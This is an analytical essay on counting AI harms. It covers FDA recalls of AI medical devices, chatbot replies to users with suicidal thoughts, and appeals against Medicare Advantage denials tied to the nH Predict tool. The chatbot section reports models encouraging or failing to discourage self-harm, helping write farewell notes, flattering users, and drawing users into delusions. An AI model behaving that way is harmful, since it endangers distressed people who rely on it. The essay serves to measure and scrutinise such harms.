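In a recall, a company removes or corrects a product that breaks the FDA's rules. Most recalls are voluntary, and the correction may be a software fix. A recall is better evidence of a fault than an unverified report, because the maker has looked into the problem and acted. But it measures faults that makers acknowledge, and gives little indication of how many patients were harmed.

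*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) a total of 182 times. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. Seventy-nine recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues put at about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

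That 43% is a share of recalls, and only about 3.4% of the AI devices had a first recall within a year. The comparison with other devices is also somewhat unfair, because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. Lee and colleagues' estimates of how long devices go without a recall allow for this and still show that recalls are concentrated early. After the first year, the rate of first recalls fell to about 1.6% a year for two years, then 0.9% a year for the next two.

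Many of the faults have little to do with AI. Lin and colleagues' list of recalls includes low battery life and a probe handle that could crack. But *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) attributes 42% of 162 AI device recalls to software design, compared with 7% of recalls for 510(k) devices generally.

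In Lee and colleagues' analysis, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation and 5.9 times as high for those from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch too early. Large companies may also be better at finding and declaring faults, in which case the recalls partly reflect diligence. In a later model, *PROACTIVE-AI*, the number of patients in clinical trials was the best predictor of recall, but the model used the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

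Ren and colleagues found a weaker link between recalls and clinical evidence. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices in the study, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. The raw recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated the one-year recall risk for a typical device that combined software with hardware and had no safety signals at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

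Hardware was a clearer predictor of recalls. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone programs. Standalone programs may be safer, or their faults may be harder to notice and easier to fix in a routine update. Lee and colleagues' count leaves out updates that the maker didn't label as recalls.

Ren and colleagues also found that devices with a European field safety notice but no MAUDE report were recalled at about four times the rate of devices with neither. But manufacturers issue these notices to announce corrective action, so a notice and a US recall may well be records of the same decision. That makes the notice much less useful as a warning.

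A lack of adverse-event reports doesn't show that a device is free of faults. Lin and colleagues found that makers had recalled 14 of the 36 devices with reports (39%) and 26 of the 655 without (4%), but they didn't establish whether the reports came before the recalls. Those 26 devices were nearly two-thirds of all the recalled devices in their study. In Ren and colleagues' data, 29 of the 43 recalled devices had no report in MAUDE. Some makers presumably found the fault before it could hurt anyone.

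### What zero reports show

About 95% of the AI devices in Lin and colleagues' study had no reports at all. How reassuring that is depends on the number of uses, *n*, and the reporting probability, *r*. If each use causes harm with probability *h*, it produces a report with probability *h* × *r*, and the chance of no reports from *n* uses is (1 − *hr*)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−*nhr*). This falls to 5% when *nhr* is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is therefore

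***h* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *r*)**

If the true rate were any higher, an analyst would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no reports. For 100,000 uses, the bounds are:

| Reporting probability | Upper bound on harm rate | Harmful events in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.003% | 3 |
| 20% | 0.015% | 15 |
| 5% | 0.06% | 60 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 300 |

At a reporting probability of 5%, the bound is twenty times as high as under full reporting. Suppose the 100,000 uses are screening scans and 600 of them show a cancer. Even if no one has reported a missed cancer, the software could be missing up to 60 of them, or one in ten. At a reporting probability of 1%, it could be missing up to half.

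Reporting delays loosen the bound further. If only half of the eventual reports have arrived, the effective reporting probability is 2.5% and the bound doubles to 0.12%. *r* also has to fit the type of harm. People may report nearly every death in which a device visibly failed but almost no missed tumours, since human readers miss tumours too.

Surveys give a rough idea of how low *r* may be. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pools studies of health professionals and devices of all kinds. About 45% of the professionals had come across an adverse event, and 17% had ever reported one. This suggests that fewer than half of those who see such events ever report one, and the share of events they report is probably lower still. Comparing staff reports with patients' records gives a more direct estimate. Where *r* remains uncertain, an analyst should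 use the lowest plausible value.

The public doesn't know *n* for AI devices either. The FDA warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that reports alone can't establish how often an event occurs or what caused it.

### Proposed reforms and their difficulties

Babic and colleagues would keep the database but have makers submit quarterly updates when they significantly retrain a device or its conditions of use change. Makers would also report on performance, including differences between demographic groups and cases where similar patients get different results. This would capture errors that fit no current category. But Babic and colleagues concede that a "substantial" change is hard to define and that makers may not know when the patients have changed. They also don't ask makers to report how many times a device is used, although they identify the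 absence of that number as a weakness.

They would also like independent investigators to examine deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. That would reduce false reports but lengthen the delay, so it would be better to file first and correct the record later. Another suggestion is a label, like a nutrition label, that describes the patients on whom the maker trained and tested the device. A hospital could use the label to see whether its own patients differ from those patients, but not to find out whether the device's accuracy has fallen since it was tested.

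Companies can object that quarterly performance updates would mean more reports and more work, when the FDA introduced summary reporting to reduce both. Babic and colleagues answer partly that the present system already burdens manufacturers with reports that are of little use for judging AI. That is a good argument for replacing some of those reports, but a weaker one for requiring quarterly updates as well.

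Lee and colleagues propose requiring tests on patients before clearance, or granting clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. Their evidence is a correlation, and stricter testing before clearance may not be enough. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, describes a study of high-risk therapeutic devices in which over a third had serious recalls, and no consistent features distinguished those devices in advance. This objection applies less to clearances that lapse if the confirmatory data come from actual use.

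The FDA has not settled how to monitor the newest devices. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for views on generative AI in medical devices, including monitoring after release. It had received hundreds of comments by early November, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

Lin and colleagues favour automated monitoring linked to electronic health records. An editorial in *The BMJ*, quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), likewise calls for active surveillance using data from routine care. Of all the proposals, this is the closest to a bank's backtest, because the records could show both how often a hospital used a device and what happened to the patients. Hospitals would have to store each AI result with the eventual diagnosis, which may take months or years. Like banks,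 which can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid, hospitals would also miss some outcomes, because doctors are less likely to order further tests for patients whose scans the software has cleared.

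## Chatbots and self-harm: news reports against usage data

Makers of medical devices must report the harms they hear about. Companies that run general-purpose chatbots mostly have no such duty, and the nearest public equivalent of the FDA's database is a pair of collections built largely from news stories. One way to see what those collections can measure is to ask how often chatbots respond badly to people in the US who disclose suicidal thoughts.

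Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, examined chatbots and self-harm using both incident databases and figures on how many people use chatbots. For 2025, they found a dozen matching entries in one database but estimated about four million conversations from the usage figures.

### How a case reaches a database

The AI Incident Database relies on contributors who send in material, mostly news articles they happen to have read. Human editors decide whether each submission describes a distinct incident. The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote about it, and 123 named people had sent in 84% of the submissions.

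The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the other collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It takes clusters of related articles from a news-tracking service and uses language models to sort them into incidents (events that led to harm) and hazards (events that plausibly could have). The monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. But its software links articles only within a rolling four-day window, so a story about a family's lawsuit a year after a death may appear as a new incident.

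Before a case can enter either database, somebody has to notice the harm and connect it with an AI system. A record of it must survive and reach a person willing to report it, and the database must then pick up the report and classify it as in scope. If a case had a 50% chance of passing each of these six steps, about 1.6% of cases would get through.

Conversations with chatbots about suicide often go unreported. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. Such secrecy may be common. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey of 202 people with recent mental health problems, found that people turned to AI mostly because they feared the consequences of confiding in someone, rather than because they couldn't get care. Someone who chose a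 chatbot to avoid telling anybody is unlikely to file an incident report. Respondents with suicidal thoughts in the past year also described more replies that facilitated harm, so the people who receive the most harmful replies may be among the least likely to report them.

The chance that a case makes the news also changes over time. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), Chung, Bernier and Hudon searched Google News for stories since November 2022 about specific people who had a psychiatric crisis after using a chatbot. They kept 71 articles about 36 cases, all published between September 2025 and January 2026. Google's ranking may favour recent stories, but lawsuits had also drawn journalists to the subject. Of the 61 articles with enough detail to code, 35 were about a death by suicide and only one cited police or medical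 records.

### Twelve entries and a count of up to 110,025

Mengesha and colleagues first specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what period, because a vague question would let an analyst count almost anything. Here the exposure is a conversation in which a US user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The event is a bad conversation, in which the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

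A language model then compared every entry in the AI Incident Database with the question. It found two full matches for 2024, both individual suicides, and twelve for 2025. It also estimated how many instances of harm each entry covered, which came to a total of two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

Only six of the twelve entries for 2025 describe individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three describe safety tests in which researchers got bad responses from chatbots, and three are composites, which cover a general pattern. Two of the composites account for nearly all of the very large count. One uses a statement by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. This figure measures exposure and doesn't show how the chatbot responded. The other counts characters rather than conversations, and covers chatbot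 characters that seemed designed to promote various harms.

The OECD monitor had eight full matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composites and duplicates, the remaining matches covered one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025.

Both databases therefore show a rise, from two individual cases to six and from one to four, and the researchers treat this as mild support for their later estimate. The support is very mild, because the program they wrote to analyse the database should abstain if either year has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two. The extra cases could also easily come from the burst of news coverage that Chung and colleagues found. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) similarly say that analysts can use such databases to tabulate roughly how often certain news events occur,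 but for little else.

### Four million conversations

No public source counts bad conversations directly, so the researchers built an estimate in four steps:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. The researchers drew straight lines between such figures to fill in the other months.
2. About 18% of those users were in the US, and ChatGPT received between 60% and 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots. This gives 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
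3. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to every chatbot gives about 51,000 relevant conversations in a week of January 2024 and 365,000 in a week of December 2025.
4. From OpenAI's tests, the researchers took the share of bad responses to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

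The annual totals and the rates they imply are:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Bad conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Bad share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Total harm is the number of conversations multiplied by the share that go badly. The number of conversations tripled and the share that went badly fell by 44%, so total harm rose by about 70% (3 × 0.56 ≈ 1.7). For the total to fall, the share that went badly would have had to drop below 20%.

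Annual totals hide what happened within 2025, however. The same assumptions, month by month, give a different picture:

| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly US users | 34 million | about 160 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations in the month | 220,000 | 1,040,000 | 1,580,000 |
| Bad share | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Bad conversations in the month | 130,000 | 620,000 | 130,000 |

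On these figures, bad conversations peaked in July 2025 and had fallen by about four-fifths by December, to their level two years earlier. Someone who saw only the annual figures would conclude that harm was still rising. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within a period, but they don't mention that their main example seems to contain one.

### Test scores in place of outcomes

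Harm per conversation is the harm estimate divided by the exposure estimate. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the bad share, so the number of users almost cancels out. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore essentially reflects OpenAI test results averaged over the year's traffic, and the calculation uses no data on complaints, incidents or injuries.

The test results come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 77% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and the October version did so in 91%. These scores are close to the 80% and 92% that Mengesha and colleagues used. They worked partly from graphs and relative changes for GPT-4o, the main earlier model, and had no data for the months of 2024 before it came out. They also assumed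 the rate stayed constant until July 2025, although OpenAI changed the model during that time and withdrew one update because it flattered users.

OpenAI picked the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". This selection probably inflates the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test ones, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000.

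Mengesha and colleagues can answer that a bias of constant size affects both years equally, so the trend still holds. Some of OpenAI's figures support this. Between the August and October versions, errors fell by 61% on the difficult test and by an estimated 65% in live use, according to OpenAI. But the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 matters more to the estimate, and there is no live-use figure for it.

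Results for Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, show that the size of an improvement can depend heavily on the test. In December 2025 the company published scores for an older model, Opus 4.1, and a newer one, Opus 4.5:

| Test on suicide and self-harm | Opus 4.1 failures | Opus 4.5 failures | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 2.8% | 1.4% | 50% |
| Longer conversations | 44% | 14% | 68% |
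| Taking over real conversations that older models had begun | 64% | 9% | 86% |

The same upgrade halved failures on the easiest test and cut them by six-sevenths on the hardest. An analyst who relied on the hardest test would overstate the improvement for users who mostly send simple messages.

OpenAI's clinicians also found a smaller improvement than the one in the estimate. They reviewed 630 difficult responses and judged that October's GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, whereas the estimate's drop from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%. If the clinicians' figure is closer to the truth and the bad share started at 60%, it was about 29% at the end of 2025, and December had about 450,000 bad conversations instead of 130,000.

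The rise in the number of bad conversations and the fall in their rate are more certain than the size of either change. Even if no chatbot had responded badly from August 2025 onward, the first seven months of the year would still have produced about 3.3 million bad conversations, well above the total for 2024. This depends on the growth in users and on chatbots being no better in early 2025 than in 2024. The fall in the rate requires only that newer models responded better than GPT-4o, and OpenAI found that they did, both in automated tests and in evaluations by its clinicians.

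### What counts as a bad response

OpenAI's tests measure whether a response fully complies with the company's guidelines. A response can fail that test without encouraging self-harm, so the failure rate can be much higher than the rate of encouragement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations of people whom chatbots had drawn into delusions. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%.

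The bad share is 43.6% under the question Mengesha and colleagues asked, which counts every message that contained no discouragement. It falls to 9.9%, or about seven messages, if only encouragement and facilitation count. These users are also far from typical, so neither figure is an estimate for chatbot users in general. The figures are useful because, unlike OpenAI's test scores, they come from real messages that chatbots wrote to people in distress.

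Replies from newer models are harder to classify as safe or harmful. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the leading models were much less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly. However, most would still help with a farewell note when the user's distress should have been obvious, sometimes while urging the user to seek support. An analyst making a yes-or-no count has to score such a mixed reply as either a success or a failure, and the trend after 2025 may depend on that choice.

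### One company's users as a stand-in for everyone's

OpenAI's 0.15% figure is for ChatGPT users worldwide in late 2025. Mengesha and colleagues apply it to US users of all chatbots in every month of a two-year period. By the end of that period, other companies' products accounted for about 40% of use.

Those products may respond worse. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes an experiment in which, in about a quarter of conversations, general chatbots failed to refer simulated teenagers to resources such as helplines. Companion chatbots, which play a character, did worse on all five measures. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) found more failures from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, than from commercial models.

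Under the extreme assumption that no company except OpenAI improved in 2025, the total would be about 5.5 million bad conversations instead of 4 million, and the bad share would still fall from 60% to about 45%. If users of other chatbots also raised suicidal thoughts twice as often as ChatGPT users, exposure would have grown by a factor of about 3.3 instead of 3. The national trend can hold despite these errors, but it could hide a worsening trend among teenagers who use companion chatbots. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers.

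The 0.15% is uncertain. OpenAI says it must accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Suppose one user in 1,000 shows suicidal intent, and the detection system catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 0.18% of users, and more than half of the flags would be wrong. But the figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the monitoring question includes anyone seeking support about suicidal thoughts. It also counts each person once a week, no matter how many conversations they have. Exposure could therefore be too low while the bad share is too high, and nobody can tell how far the two errors offset each other in the totals.

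Definitions have an even larger effect on estimates of mental health use in general. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to classify 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. It classified 0.21% as a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem and 4.90%, 23 times as many, as mentioning mental health at all. In a check by human readers, a third of the conversations the model flagged had nothing to do with mental health. A company that changed its definition from one year to the next could create or hide a large trend.

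### Tiers, trajectories and the option to abstain

Mengesha and colleagues rank evidence in four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, and tier 2 combines partial sources. In tier 3, experts give a plausible range. In tier 4, the analyst abstains because that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. The weaker of the harm and exposure estimates sets the confidence in the result. For chatbots, both estimates are tier 2, so the confidence is "medium".

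The researchers then compare the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per use, and name four combinations:

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

The researchers classify the chatbot case as "mitigating", but they stress that the number of victims could still be growing.

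They also estimate the probability of each classification. They assume that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and draw random values within those ranges. This gives 59% for mitigating, 10% for escalating and 32% for unclassifiable. Most of the 32% comes from an adjustment that penalises doubt about a trend's direction. Without it, the same formula gives mitigating about 82%. The draws also treat errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated one from the other, and the error factors are rough judgements. The 59% therefore supports little more than the conclusion that mitigating is more likely than not.

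Their analysis of self-driving cars uses tier 1 data for harm. Federal crash reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so reports per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4. The model assigns this trend a 91% probability of being "mitigating". But from June 2025, NHTSA let companies leave out many minor crashes, so some of the fall must come from the new rules, even though the source is official. The analysis makes no allowance for this.

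The researchers abstain from classifying wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. They found a few documented cases a year and a total of about 60,000 searches by federal agencies, but no count of searches by state and local police, who run most of them. Abstaining keeps an analyst from mistaking missing reports for good news. The gap between the figures is even wider for chatbots, with six individual cases in one database and an estimated four million bad conversations. The researchers could classify the chatbot case mainly because OpenAI had published the relevant percentages in a blog post.

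### Company figures since October 2025

OpenAI's 0.15% appears to be the latest public figure of its kind. ChatGPT has gained users since that figure was published, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the weekly total at more than 900 million in February. If the share had not changed, about 1.35 million people worldwide were having such conversations each week.

OpenAI's next detailed results, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), include no new estimate of that share. OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests where the warning signs were spread across several conversations. Without the starting scores, readers can't calculate the failure rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60% or from 60% to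 90%.

Anthropic's post gives no prevalence figure for suicidal conversations with Claude. The 0.075% it reports is how often two of Anthropic's models refused harmless requests on the subject. Google had published no comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

Companies can publish rates with a clear denominator when they want to. The Decoder reports that Anthropic searched Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in about one in 1,300. A similar rate for bad responses to suicidal users, published each year with the same definition, would replace the most doubtful steps in the estimate.

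### What the reporting laws add

Legal duties to report AI incidents are new and mostly concern other kinds of harm. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to a few large developers. The table draws on the account by Mengesha and colleagues, with state start dates from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

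| Law | Who reports | What counts | Start | Must reports be public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | August 2026 in the Act as passed | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | August 2025 | No |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | January 2026 | No |
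| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | January 1, 2027 | No |

It is uncertain when Article 73 will start to apply, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York will give them 72 hours, so reporting delays should be short for the events these laws cover.

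A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not qualify in either state, because it is neither a catastrophe on the scale the laws describe nor a security breach. In Europe, a death might count as a serious incident if investigators linked it to the model. A bad response that injured no one almost certainly would not count, and most of the estimated four million are of that kind.

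Mengesha and colleagues mention no duty under any of these laws to report how much people use a system. Even if the reports became public, an analyst would still lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate. The EU Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and an accompanying code of practice calls for the same monitoring of the most powerful general-purpose models. Neither prescribes a method of analysis. A company could therefore count both its relevant conversations and the bad ones without publishing either number.

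## Appeals against Medicare Advantage care denials

When a US health insurer refuses to pay for care, the patient or the doctor can appeal, and the insurer must review the case. Medicare Advantage is the version of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, that private insurers run for a fixed payment per member. These insurers must report how many requests they deny and how many of the denials patients appeal. Analysts lack such counts for chatbots, whose users usually have nobody to appeal to when they get a harmful reply.

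Successful appeals are an imperfect measure of insurer error, because most patients never appeal and an insurer can reverse a denial for other reasons. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, the plaintiffs use successful appeals to argue that an algorithm was wrong nine times out of ten.

### nH Predict and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth reviews requests for care after a hospital stay for UnitedHealth and other insurers. Much of this care takes place in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation. naviHealth's program, nH Predict, uses the records of similar past patients to estimate how long a patient will stay, how much therapy they will need, how far they will recover and where they will go afterwards.

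The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the nH Predict program in place of doctors' judgement and stopped paying for care that patients still needed. They put the program's error rate at 90%, based on how often appeals led to a reversal. They also allege that UnitedHealth could rely on appeals being rare, with only about 0.2% of patients filing one.

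UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use the estimates to plan patients' discharges and to help choose case review dates. A coordinator can approve more care but can't deny it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's rules "without relying on nH Predict".

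Even on this account, the program could affect who loses coverage, because a short estimate can bring a review forward, and denials result from reviews.

nH Predict does make a forecast that someone could backtest, the length of stay. But if the forecast influences when the insurer stops paying, the test is worth little. Suppose the program predicts 16 days, the insurer stops paying on day 16, and the patient can't afford to stay longer. The prediction will look perfect even if the patient needed 25 days. An analyst therefore needs separate evidence of what the patient needed, and a successful appeal may provide some.

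### The case after the March 2026 order

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A court could decide that without determining how many denials were medically wrong. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) also bases damages partly on a "price premium" that members paid for the insurance, which doesn't require a count of wrong denials either.

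On March 9, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce much of the evidence the plaintiffs had requested (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company must hand over documents dating back to January 2017 on how it handles skilled nursing claims. It must also produce analyses of nH Predict, records of how and why naviHealth developed it, and files from UnitedHealth's internal AI review board. It may withhold the program's source code, data and rules, and the medical guidelines behind it. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, UnitedHealth must also identify the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class.

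The court put off deciding the central question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, requires the plaintiffs to seek class certification by December 31, 2026, and says the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may have changed because the magistrate judge's September 1 *Scheduling Order* (2026) asked both sides to propose changes to the remaining deadlines. It also allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs more time for their experts.

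In the March order, the court also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is a reason to investigate nH Predict, but UnitedHealth started using the contractor and its software at the same time, so the increase could as easily have come from naviHealth's staff and instructions as from the software.

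### The Inspector General's count

The best public figures on skilled nursing denials come from the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits federal health programs. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), uses prior authorization decisions made in June 2024 by 19 insurers that cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members. In prior authorization, the insurer decides before care begins whether it will pay.

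The insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, while insurers denied 11% of the requests they handled themselves and other contractors denied 9%. The insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that the share was 99.7% for UnitedHealth's own members.

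The study measures denials but does not isolate the effect of any algorithm on them. To isolate that effect, the Inspector General would have had to compare similar patients whose reviewers did and did not use an algorithm. UnitedHealth also says that care coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, over a year before the month in the study. If so, the program played no part in these denials. The named plaintiffs' cases are about whether to keep paying for a stay that has already begun, rather than whether to authorise one in advance.

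LeadingAge, an association of care providers, blamed the software anyway. Its *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* says that naviHealth uses an algorithm to decide prior authorisations, and treats the 97% as a measure of how often such tools "get the decision wrong". The figures can't support that, because naviHealth's higher denial rate might be due to its training, the insurers that hire it or the patients it reviews.

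### Why the bounds run from 17% to 99%

Suppose for now that every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld denial was right. Out of 1,000 skilled nursing denials, patients appeal 180. Insurers reverse 171 of these and uphold 9. The appeals don't show how many of the other 820 denials were wrong.

If all 820 were right, 171 of the 1,000 denials were wrong. If all 820 were wrong, the total is 991. The share of wrong denials is therefore somewhere between about 17% and 99%. For any share of denials appealed, *a*, and any share of appeals reversed, *v*, the bounds are:

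**lowest = *a* × *v***

**highest = 1 − *a* × (1 − *v*)**

The gap between them is 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed, so it doesn't depend on the reversal rate. Even if the insurers had reversed every appeal, the range would still run from 18% to 100%.

The same formula works for other kinds of care. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports reversals for two costlier kinds of facility, inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals. KFF, a health policy research organisation, gives the corresponding appeal rates in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the figures for all services combined.

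| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| The lawsuit's figures | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | almost 100% |

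On appeal, skilled nursing denials were reversed more than twice as often as long-term hospital denials. The lowest possible error rates across all denials are much closer, at 17% and 13% respectively. Patients appealed twice as large a share of the hospital denials, so more of the errors could be found.

The last row shows that the low appeal rate cited in the lawsuit weakens the reversal rate as evidence of an overall error rate. If only two patients in 1,000 appeal, a 90% reversal rate provides almost no information about the other 998. The low appeal rate does support a different complaint, that whatever errors UnitedHealth made mostly went uncorrected.

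For skilled nursing, the overall error rate depends mostly on how many of the 820 unappealed denials were wrong. It would be 25% if a tenth of them were wrong and 58% if half were. It would reach the 95% that the reversal rate suggests only if the unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

Appeals also reveal only mistaken denials, because nobody appeals when an insurer approves care that the patient didn't need. Banks, by contrast, learn only about mistaken approvals from defaults, since a loan they rejected can't default.

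### Whether a reversal marks an error

Insurers dispute that a reversed denial means the first decision was wrong. Their trade association, AHIP, responded that doctors' offices often leave information out of the first request and supply it on appeal (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). In that case, the first reviewer may have been right to deny the request based on the information available. AHIP also objected that the Inspector General's figures mix medical denials with administrative ones, such as those issued because the provider is outside the insurer's network.

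Insurers may also judge appeals more leniently than initial requests. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. If that reviewer overturns the denial, it would hurt the insurer's star ratings, which are Medicare's public quality scores. KFF points out that an insurer that expects few appeals may therefore prefer to grant the ones it receives.

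Figures for 2025 fit this explanation. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage. The rates were lower in two markets without automatic outside review, at 47% in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplace.

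But automatic review can't fully explain the 95%, because it applies equally to rehabilitation and long-term hospital denials, and insurers reversed fewer than half of those. Money may explain some of the difference. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $43,000 for a long-term hospital stay in 2023, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $16,000 for skilled nursing, so insurers save least by defending a skilled nursing denial.

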